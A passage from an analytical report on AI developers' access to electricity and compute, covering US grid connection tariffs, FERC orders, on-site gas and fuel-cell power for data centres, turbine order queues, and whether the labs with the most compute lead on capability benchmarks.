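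The tariff does favour companies that were there first. According to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*, existing data centres and expansions under 25 megawatts don't have to accept the full new terms, so a newcomer competes with neighbours that pay for a smaller minimum. However, a customer that wants to reduce its contracted capacity can assign up to 25% of its load to another data centre. For the 500-megawatt customer, that is 125 megawatts, enough for a sizeable neocloud site. But the holder decides who gets it and could choose a company it already has ties to.

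A high minimum payment also makes it expensive to hoard grid capacity. At the assumed price, a company that held 500 megawatts in Ohio without using it would lose about $41 million a year once the full minimum applied, while in Texas it could get most of its security back. Anyone worried about large developers hoarding capacity should probably prefer Ohio's approach, even though its terms look harsher to a small applicant.

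Critics think the tariff's terms are too harsh for everyone. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the tariff may drive data centres to other states. It also says signed agreements could raise Ohio's data-centre demand from about 600 megawatts to as much as 3.7 gigawatts by 2030. Many of those agreements may predate the tariff, so the figure doesn't show whether the new terms deter customers.

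### Federal rules in late 2026

State regulators decide the retail terms that AEP Ohio and Entergy offer, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the transmission network that connects these utilities to the rest of the country. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy told FERC to make rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large customers.

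Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains that FERC considered a general rule but decided it would take too long. On 18 June 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or change them. It named five subjects, including faster studies, clearer allocation of transmission costs and new services for customers who can reduce their demand.

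Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that these orders did not themselves change any operator's rules. They also cover only part of the country. The six regional operators don't include ERCOT, and National Law Review notes that FERC took no action outside the areas the six run, which leaves out Memphis. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), states still control the terms of retail sales, who may sell power, and where developers may build, so a confidential contract like Meta's would still be a state matter.

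FERC's clearest decision on equal treatment came on 9 October, when it rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation to the grid. FERC said that this intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The plan would have given firmer service to developers that could pay for new power plants, which the biggest companies can do most easily. If FERC had accepted it, those companies would have had an open advantage in getting better connections, under published rules.

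PJM and other grid operators filed proposals with FERC on 16 November to change how large customers connect to the grid. PJM now wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generating capacity, and making costs clearer, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). FERC has not ruled on the proposals, so a developer applying in December 2026 cannot yet rely on the new process.

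It also isn't settled who pays when a new customer makes the wider network more expensive. The customer usually pays for equipment that only it uses. The cost of strengthening a line 50 miles away is harder to assign, because other customers benefit too. Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) explains that FERC faulted PJM's rules for doing too little to stop such costs shifting from large customers to others. If everyone shares the cost of a line, households help pay for a data centre's connection. If the first applicant pays for the whole line, a small developer may give up where a large one would not, and the next customer to connect may benefit without paying.

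### Faster connection for customers who can switch off

A grid needs enough capacity for its busiest hours, which may come on a few very hot or cold days. A customer who agrees to use less power during those hours may be able to connect before the utility has finished every upgrade. Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* that customers who arrive ready to do this will get power sooner. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the central United States, already has FERC's approval for this type of service, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

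For an AI developer the trade is very attractive. Suppose the 500-megawatt customer has to shut down for 50 hours a year. Using Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 billion a year for each gigawatt of IT power:

- 500 megawatts ÷ 1.2 ≈ 417 megawatts of IT power
- 0.417 × $8.5 billion ≈ $3.5 billion of computing capacity a year
- $3.5 billion × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $20 million lost to interruptions

If the developer gets its connection a year sooner, it gains about $3.5 billion worth of capacity and gives up $20 million of it. Almost any developer should accept that trade, so flexibility could help newcomers get ahead of larger companies that insist on uninterrupted power.

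Large companies may find it easier to be flexible about their electricity use. A lab can save a training run and resume it later, but its users expect answers at any hour. A company with data centres in several regions can temporarily send users' requests to another region, while a start-up with one site needs batteries or generators. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries in Memphis, as much as its grid supply at the time, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. Google has negotiated its own demand-response contract with an AEP utility in Indiana.

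Texas requires some large customers to accept power interruptions. In an emergency, ERCOT may tell certain large customers to run their backup generators or reduce their demand, according to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025). In July 2026 the commission required one data centre to be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes and barred it from paid demand-response programmes tied to its power arrangement, Utility Dive reports. When every new customer has to accept interruption, a developer cannot get connected sooner by offering to accept it.

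The technical rules cost money too. Texas now requires data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances on the grid, because thousands of megawatts switching off at once could cause a blackout. In E&E News's *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, an industry representative said compliance would cost members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. The 500-megawatt customer would therefore pay $250 million to $500 million, several times the collateral in the Ohio example. The estimate comes from an opponent of the rule, so it may be high, but the cost per megawatt would be similar for large and small developers.

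### Who has had to wait

Most start-ups never enter these queues. A company that wants 4,000 GB200s needs about 12 megawatts, including cooling, which is below the threshold for the special terms in both Texas and Ohio. It will normally rent space or chips in a building that someone else has connected to the grid. A power shortage can still affect it, but through high rents or full data centres rather than a utility's refusal to connect it.

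Mid-sized developers, such as a neocloud that wants 100 or 200 megawatts, are the most exposed. They have to go through the full connection process, usually without Meta's bargaining power or Google's credit rating. If large developers are displacing others, these companies should be waiting longer than hyperscalers that applied at the same time in the same place.

Public figures can't confirm or rule out that large developers get grid connections that others cannot. ERCOT's totals show how much power applicants want, but not how long a 100-megawatt applicant waits compared with a 1,000-megawatt one. Comparing average waits would mislead, because a larger request usually needs more new equipment. A fair test would match applicants by location, date and readiness, and include those who gave up.

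There is equally little evidence on households and ordinary small businesses. AEP Ohio stopped signing with data centres partly to protect its other customers, and MLGW said it had made sure that everyone else in Memphis would have the power they needed. Some housing projects or small factories may still have had to wait. Concerns about bills are better documented. Governor Abbott told Texas regulators in June 2026 to make data centres pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need, yet in September those regulators dropped the fee of $50,000 per megawatt.

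The Texas audit could produce better evidence. According to Pillsbury, ERCOT is checking who owns each project and how far it has progressed, among other things. If ERCOT published those details with application dates, outsiders could see for the first time how many of the 474 gigawatts belong to a few AI companies, and whether those companies' projects reached Batch Zero ahead of others that were just as ready.

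## Whether on-site power plants are open only to the largest developers

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can build a power plant beside its data centre, or pay another company to run one there. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity doesn't pass through the meter between the site and the public network. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* lists 59 American data centres that plan to do this, with about 90 gigawatts of generating capacity in total. Only about 2 gigawatts were running by mid-2026, three quarters of it at xAI's two sites near Memphis.

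Much more is on order. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for AI sites of this kind. Buyers still need a permit, a gas supply and a building before they can use the generators.

### Why developers pay more for their own power

In the busiest part of Virginia, a new data centre can wait seven years for a grid connection. The local utility told one developer, Vantage, that it could not connect a new site for many years, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines instead, and they have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025.

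On-site power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid, according to Rabobank's *The sprint*. That difference is small beside what a working data centre earns. Microsoft, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay the neocloud Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of chips in New Jersey:

- Extra cost of on-site power, using midpoints: $132.50 − $92.50 = $40 per megawatt-hour
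- $40 × 8,760 hours ≈ $350,000 a year for each megawatt
- Rent: $17.4 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 300 megawatts = $11.6 million a year for each megawatt

The extra cost of on-site power would take about 3% of the rent. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* puts it at 2% to 6% of revenue. Revenue overstates the gain from opening early because the owner also has to pay for the chips and the building. Epoch AI estimates those and other costs at $8.5 million a year per megawatt, which would leave about $3 million, still far more than the extra $350,000 for power.

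Latitude Media's *Is the gas turbine bottleneck solving itself?* reports that most developers still prefer the grid because it is cheaper and more reliable. They use their own plants until they can connect to the grid, which may take up to ten years, and then keep them as backup.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Small gas turbines are either jet engines adapted for use on the ground or industrial turbines designed for it. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine does. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

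The building costs and most of the waiting times below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The last column is a rough calculation. It assumes that the owner pays off the plant over ten years at 10% interest, runs it at 80% of capacity and buys gas at $4 per million British thermal units (a measure of heat). It also assumes that generating a kilowatt-hour takes 10,000 of those units in a turbine, 8,500 in an engine and 6,500 in a fuel cell.

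| Equipment | Cost to build, per kilowatt | Delivery | Installation | Capital and fuel, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-derived turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $80–86 |
| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | $75–82 |
| Engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks to 10 months | $74–80 |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | From about 90 days | Weeks | $96–119 |

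A real plant costs more to run because it needs maintenance and spare generators. To supply 200 megawatts reliably, a developer might install 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, or 286 megawatts in all. Equipment prices have also risen since late 2025. GE Vernova, the largest American turbine maker, expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

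The 90-day delivery time for fuel cells applies only while the main maker, Bloom Energy, has units available. In mid-2026 it was making about one gigawatt of fuel cells a year, and a single project in New Mexico calls for 2.45 gigawatts.

Utilities usually buy much larger turbines, of around 400 megawatts each, which burn less fuel for the same output. These take three to seven years to arrive, and losing one would shut down most of a site. Only one of the projects Thomas reviewed plans to use them.

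Most gas-powered sites also need batteries. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, so xAI added batteries to absorb them. Liberty Energy, which builds gas plants for such sites, says its data-centre clients install about half as much battery power as gas power.

### Permits and the dispute over xAI's turbines

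A US air permit depends mainly on how much pollution a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. Above 250 tons of any one pollutant, a simple gas plant faces a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues work out what this means for a plant with good pollution controls that emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour:

- 250 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour ≈ 241 US tons a year
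- The plant reaches 250 tons at about 259 megawatts

In Dallas and Houston, which already have too much ozone, the limit is 25 tons, so the same plant would reach it at about 26 megawatts. Small plants are therefore easier to permit than large ones, and fuel cells are easier still. Texas authorised a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in under four weeks, for a fee of $900.

OpenAI and Oracle have faced delays at their New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, despite their size and famous customers. The site's developer first applied to run two turbine plants, each designed to keep emissions just under 250 tons. The state objected that nobody could enforce such a narrow margin, and the public submitted 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. The state's Supreme Court halted the new permit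 proceeding in August and refused to lift the halt in September.

xAI started running its generators first and sought permanent permits later. It brought truck-mounted generators to Memphis in June 2024 and had its first chips running by early September. Local groups objected that it was operating turbines without air permits. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

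That same month an xAI affiliate bought a former power-station site in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line from its second Memphis data centre. Mississippi let trailer-mounted turbines run there for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, with no air permit. In March 2026 the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. A federal lawsuit over the earlier exemption was still pending in September. The opponents' case may have become stronger in January, when the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that turbines of this size must meet federal emission standards even if they are portable.

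xAI has therefore kept its power so far. ServerNews also lists a possible fine of $6.1 million over the company's data-centre construction in Mississippi, along with a new court case over the turbines. At the rent Microsoft pays Nebius, a single megawatt earns that much in about six months.

Another developer could have asked Mississippi for the same exemption, so it was not clearly a privilege. But a start-up with one site would take a much bigger risk than xAI, because a court order to switch off its power plant could put it out of business.

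### Who holds the turbine makers' reserved places

Turbine makers sell places in their future production much as a builder sells flats before construction:

1. The customer signs a reservation agreement and pays a deposit, usually non-refundable, for a delivery slot in a particular year.
2. When its project is further along, it turns the reservation into a firm order.
3. If the project fails, it may be able to sell the slot to another company.

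In GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026), the company reports 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract at the end of June, of which 53 were firm orders and 63 were reservations. The total had been 83 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said it was now taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. That fits the company's output, which in GE Vernova's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) it expected to reach 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026:

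- 116 gigawatts ÷ 20 gigawatts a year ≈ 5.8 years of production

The queue has since grown. By the time it reported third-quarter results, GE Vernova had signed agreements for 52 gigawatts since January, and it expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year.

GE Vernova's gas equipment has about 100 buyers in 25 countries. A fifth of them are data-centre operators, so AI companies don't seem to have taken most of the places in the queue. But GE Vernova doesn't name the buyers or give each one's share, and the 20 or so data-centre operators could account for much more than a fifth of the gigawatts in the queue. Some utilities in the queue are also buying turbines mainly to serve data centres.

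Newcomers can evidently get places in the queue for turbines. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them. One buyer took over another's slot for 16% above the original price, or 46% once all costs were included. On a $100 million order, that premium would be $16 million to $46 million for power several years sooner. A start-up with money can therefore buy an earlier place, which fits the open-market view, although it pays more than a company that reserved early.

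Buyers have also found other suppliers. Twenty-two manufacturers had won large orders for off-grid data centres by September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers got round the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared. Caterpillar, best known for construction machinery, supplies a third of the equipment in the projects Thomas tracks. Utilities want few of the smaller engines, so AI companies have less competition for them.

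Cully Cavness, co-founder of the data-centre developer Crusoe, said the company had "bought all the turbines we can get" and still had chips with no power. In December 2025 it ordered 29 more, for $1.25 billion, from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft start-up that had never sold a power turbine. The turbines should provide 1.21 gigawatts, with the first due in 2027. Only a company that can risk a billion dollars on an untested product can do this.

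### OpenAI's plants in Texas

Crusoe built the gas plant at OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. It ordered ten GE Vernova turbines in December 2024. By January 2026 it had finished the first part of the plant, which has five turbines from GE Vernova and five from Caterpillar and can produce 360 megawatts. Another 19 turbines, ordered in June 2025, would help bring the total to about a gigawatt.

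The plant lets OpenAI start large training runs before the full grid connection is ready. Because training can tolerate power cuts, Crusoe needed fewer spare generators. Once the grid connection is complete, the turbines can serve as backup in place of the usual diesel generators.

A second OpenAI site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is meant to run entirely off the grid. The power company VoltaGrid is installing about 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines there to supply 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Most of the difference covers cooling on hot days, and 10% to 17% is spare capacity. The site was close to starting operations in September 2026.

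### Nuclear contracts and power from a neighbouring plant

The electricity from Microsoft's best-known power contract will go into the PJM grid, not directly to a data centre. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, which persuaded the owner, Constellation, to restart it. The reactor, which can produce about 835 megawatts, had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2025 Constellation moved its target for the restart from 2028 to 2027. Microsoft will count the electricity against what its data centres in the region use, but each building still needs an ordinary grid connection.

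Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft would pay $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour. If the reactor runs 90% of the time:

- 835 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 90% ≈ 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year
- 6.6 million × $112.50 ≈ $740 million a year, or nearly $15 billion over 20 years

Few companies could make such a promise, and the owner of a restarted reactor can sell its output only once. Meta has likewise contracted for 2.1 gigawatts from existing nuclear plants owned by Vistra. These deals fit the lock-up view better than anything in the market for gas engines, because nobody can build another large reactor within a few years.

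Amazon's contract with Talen Energy began as a direct connection, in which a cable runs from the power station to the data centre on the plant's side of the meter. In March 2024 Amazon bought a data-centre campus beside Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $650 million, and planned to draw up to 960 megawatts from the plant. A data centre connected this way can start sooner if the plant and its wires already exist, and it may avoid some of the network charges that other customers pay.

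Those customers had reason to object, because the site would still depend on the grid if the reactor stopped, and power that had gone to the public would now go to Amazon. Two utility companies, AEP and Exelon, argued that the deal could shift up to $140 million a year in network costs to other people. In November 2024, FERC voted two to one against raising the direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts.

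Amazon and Talen replaced the plan in June 2025. Amazon will now buy up to 1,920 megawatts, most of Talen's share of the plant, until 2042. It will receive the power through the grid like other customers.

In a broader ruling in December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they did not set clear terms for data centres that share a site with a power plant. It told PJM to let such customers choose how much grid service they want, including service that PJM can interrupt. For example, a 500-megawatt data centre that gets 400 megawatts from the on-site plant could pay for 100 megawatts of firm grid service. If the plant failed, the data centre would have to cut its use to 100 megawatts.

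Published terms should help smaller developers, who could not easily negotiate a private deal like the one Amazon and Talen attempted. Smaller developers still have to find a plant owner willing to sell to them.

Texas also allows direct supply. In May 2026 its regulators approved an arrangement for a 1,099-megawatt gas plant to supply a 760-megawatt data centre in Freestone County. Under both deals Texas had approved by then, the data centre must stop drawing on the plant within 30 minutes if the grid operator needs the power.

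### Who rents from independent developers

Defenders of the open-market view can point out that many of these plants belong to independent companies such as Crusoe, which need tenants and have no AI lab of their own to favour. A start-up could rent a building with power already installed instead of becoming a power company. So far, however, the main tenants are very large:

| Site | Developer or power supplier | On-site power | Customer |
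|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 360 MW running, about 1 GW planned | Oracle and OpenAI |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage and VoltaGrid | About 2.3 GW | Oracle and OpenAI |
| Armstrong County, Texas | Crusoe | 933 MW planned | Google |
| New Albany, Ohio | Williams | 400 MW | Meta |
| Mason County, West Virginia | Nscale and partners | 2 GW planned at first | Microsoft, for 1.35 GW |
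| Vineland, New Jersey | Nebius and DataOne | 328 MW planned | Microsoft |

Crusoe's next big campus, in Wyoming, appears to follow the same pattern. It will include 900 megawatts of fuel cells, the same amount that Google is due to deploy in that state. OpenAI and Anthropic have together signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of behind-the-meter power.

Financing is a large part of the obstacle to building on-site power plants. A plant for one gigawatt of IT power costs about $5 billion, and lenders want a financially strong tenant before they fund it, as they do for the data centre itself. But the tenant wants a believable opening date, which the developer can't offer until it has paid deposits on the equipment. A hyperscaler can solve this problem by signing a long lease.

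Some developers would probably welcome a less famous tenant. By mid-2026 a 4.5-gigawatt project at Homer City, Pennsylvania, had no main customer, and neither did Joule Capital's campus in Utah, which had ordered 4 gigawatts of engines. A start-up still might not be able to rent at either site, because the developers may be holding out for a customer whose lease will satisfy their lenders.

### How small a project can be

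Nothing about the equipment requires a huge site. Gas engines come in sizes from half a megawatt, and Bloom's fuel cells from about a third of one. A company that needs 12 megawatts for 4,000 GB200s could install six 3-megawatt engines, four to run and two as spares. The larger example uses the 26 engines described earlier, and both use the middle of the price range for engines and Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt for the data centre:

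| | Small site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 12 MW | 200 MW |
| Engines installed | 18 MW | 286 MW |
| Cost of the engines | $33 million | $529 million |
| Cost of the building and chips | About $320 million | About $5.4 billion |
| Engines as a share of that cost | 10% | 10% |

Relative to its size, the small site pays about as much for its engines as the large one. If it used 30-megawatt turbines, it would need at least two to have a spare, for a total of 60 megawatts, five times what it needs. Some other costs do not fall with the size of the site, including a gas pipeline, the permit application and a crew on call day and night.

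The smallest working example is in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a data centre since June 2025 on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate a site would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with about six for the average US grid connection. That much downtime is tolerable for training models but awkward for serving paying users. A larger example is Amazon's site in Hilliard, Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio is supplying 72.9 megawatts of fuel cells.

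On-site power therefore makes technical sense from roughly 10 megawatts, if gas or enough land for solar panels is nearby. The length of the commitment is a bigger obstacle for a start-up. The engines in this example take ten years to pay off, while many start-ups want chips for only one to three years. Renting the generators, as xAI did in Memphis, would shorten the commitment. A neocloud could also own the plant and use it to serve a series of start-ups, if its lender accepts the risk of gaps between tenants.

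## Whether the developers with the most compute have led so far

Unequal access to chips and power would matter much less if extra compute did little to improve a lab's models. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI probably had the most compute of any lab at the end of 2025, and ten months later it tied with Anthropic for the top score on a leading index of AI capability, though Anthropic had only about two thirds as much compute. Meta's lab may have had nearly as much as Anthropic, but its models were well behind.

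A lab can lead by reaching a capability first, by staying ahead once rivals respond, or by offering the capability to everyone who wants it. Compute seems to help much more with some of these than with others.

### How compute can produce a lead

A lab with more chips can train a larger model or use more training data, either of which generally makes the model better. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, although data on closed models is scarce after early 2025. If that pace continues, a lab whose supply of chips stopped growing would soon be unable to match its rivals' newest runs.

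More chips also allow more experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea will work in a large model until they try it at a realistic scale. Most of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Suppose Alder, the large hypothetical developer, can test ten ideas a month and Birch, the small one, can test two. Even if Birch's researchers are just as good, they would need five times as long to test the same ideas.

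The last route is through customers, because a lab that can serve more paying users earns more money to spend on its next chips.

All three uses compete for the same hardware. Before OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 between developing models and serving users, a higher share had gone to research and training in 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's research compute still grew, because its whole fleet did. If the even split held at the end of 2025:

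- End of 2024: at most 386,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, which was OpenAI's entire fleet
- End of 2025: 1,743,000 × 50% ≈ 870,000

Total compute is only a rough guide to how much a lab puts into building models, because labs also use compute to serve users. OpenAI has around a billion of them. Anthropic could have matched OpenAI's research compute by giving 73% of its own smaller fleet to research (870,000 ÷ 1,190,000).

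### Compute rank against model rank

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The table below compares each lab's compute with its best ECI score in October 2026, as given by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The third column expresses each lab's compute gap as time. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year, so a lab's distance behind it in months is:

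12 × ln(OpenAI's compute ÷ the lab's compute) ÷ ln 4

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Months behind OpenAI in compute | Best ECI score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | – | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Under 1 | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | About 3 | 169 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | About 5 | Not among the leaders |
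| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | About 9 | Not among the leaders |

The rankings by compute and by ECI score agree only loosely. Google DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic but scored three points lower, which is a small difference. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points is less than three months of progress. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for single models have often been three to five points wide.

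The scores also change over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. The October figures for the two models are 169 and 166.

Compute and results matched more closely a year or two earlier. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had about twice as much compute as Anthropic. OpenAI set three of the first four ECI records after September 2024, and Google DeepMind set the other.

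Which lab comes first also depends on the skill. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. The pattern continued in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the ECI. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, but did badly at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the same model second on its own index.

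### How Anthropic kept up with less

Anthropic is the best test of whether the lab with the most compute leads, because it competed with OpenAI while having roughly 70% as much power capacity.

That figure is for the end of 2025, and both labs added a lot of compute before the October scores. Spending gives a rough idea of how the gap changed. Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute in the first three quarters of 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the whole year, or $37.5 billion over three quarters if spread evenly. Anthropic therefore spent around half as much, or somewhat more than half if OpenAI's spending rose during the year. Anthropic also paid high prices for some of its capacity.

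Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, allow an earlier comparison, closer to the date of the compute estimates. On the cybersecurity version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scores 165 and GPT-5.5 scores 162.

This counts against the idea that a modest advantage in compute decides which lab leads. When two labs are each quadrupling their compute every year, the one with 70% of the other's compute is about three months behind, and a good research decision could easily make up that gap. The evidence here is much weaker for judging a large advantage, because none of the top three labs had even twice the compute of another.

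Anthropic's case also shows that a lead in models can help a developer get more compute, as well as the reverse. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 site only after that. Anthropic may well rank closer to OpenAI in compute by the end of 2026, but this will be partly because its models were already selling.

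### Meta, SpaceXAI and the limits of compute

If compute were enough, Meta's lab should have been close to Anthropic. Its central estimate was only 16% lower, although the uncertainty is wide.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes results from the HANDBOOK.md test, which checks whether a model follows long company policies while using workplace tools. Anthropic's best model scored 52.3%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 44%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 36.6% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 33.9%. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the four but outscored Google and Meta, which had far more computing power. One test of office work can't show how good a model is in general, but these results would be surprising if compute mattered more than everything else.

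Meta set up its lab only in 2025, and a new team needs time to turn chips into models. SpaceXAI's record is harder to explain. Its parent rented chips to Anthropic instead of keeping them all for the lab, which suggests the lab was also short of something else, such as researchers or customers. Musk's later search for outside chips suggests compute has since become a tighter limit.

No lab with little compute has ranked first. The three labs with the highest scores in October probably also had the most compute. Compute on this scale looks close to necessary for being first, but ranking first rather than third in compute has made no consistent difference.

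### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models cover a wider range of cases, because many of their developers have far less compute than the frontier labs. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points.

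A lag in months is the time since closed models were as good as the best open one is now. Epoch AI's October 2026 comparison for cybersecurity shows how this works:

1. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160.
2. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a March model with 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model with 162.
3. The open model was therefore where closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

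At the usual pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal a lag of almost seven months. A four-month lag therefore suggests that closed models were improving faster than usual in early 2026.

Later measurements cover narrower skills and mostly show longer lags. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes two others.

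| Published | Skill | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 (AI Security Institute) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These figures don't prove that the general gap has grown since May, because open models may simply be weaker at these skills.

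The choice of test affects the measured gap at least as much as the date does. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can train on questions like those in a public test, even unintentionally, which makes their models look better than they are. Closed models can gain in this way too, but the larger gap on private tests suggests that open ones gain more.

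Closed models also did better than open ones on realistic work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and none reliably met its standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open models struggled even with those. For many practical purposes, open models probably trail closed ones by more than the average of four months.

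### Chinese labs since DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example of a lab that did well with few chips. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on four tests, setting the best result of each period to 100. In the early days Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 to the 75.7 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, according to *How far behind are open models?*

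Chinese labs have not overtaken American ones, though many people took R1 as a sign that they could do so with far less hardware. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Chinese labs have kept releasing strong models. In July 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion (Tunguz, 2026). Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November. Labs short of compute can evidently still train very large models.

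Chinese labs are much closer in capability than in chips. All Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose that one developer had a fifth of them:

- 1,743,000 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 8.7 times less than OpenAI
- 12 × ln(8.7) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 19 months behind in compute

Its models would nonetheless be perhaps four to ten months behind. Part of the explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. Once a lab has shown that a method works, others can skip the experiments that failed, and they also benefit from published research and better chips. But two other explanations would mean that Chinese developers depend on compute more than one would infer from the chips they own.

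### Borrowed answers and rented chips

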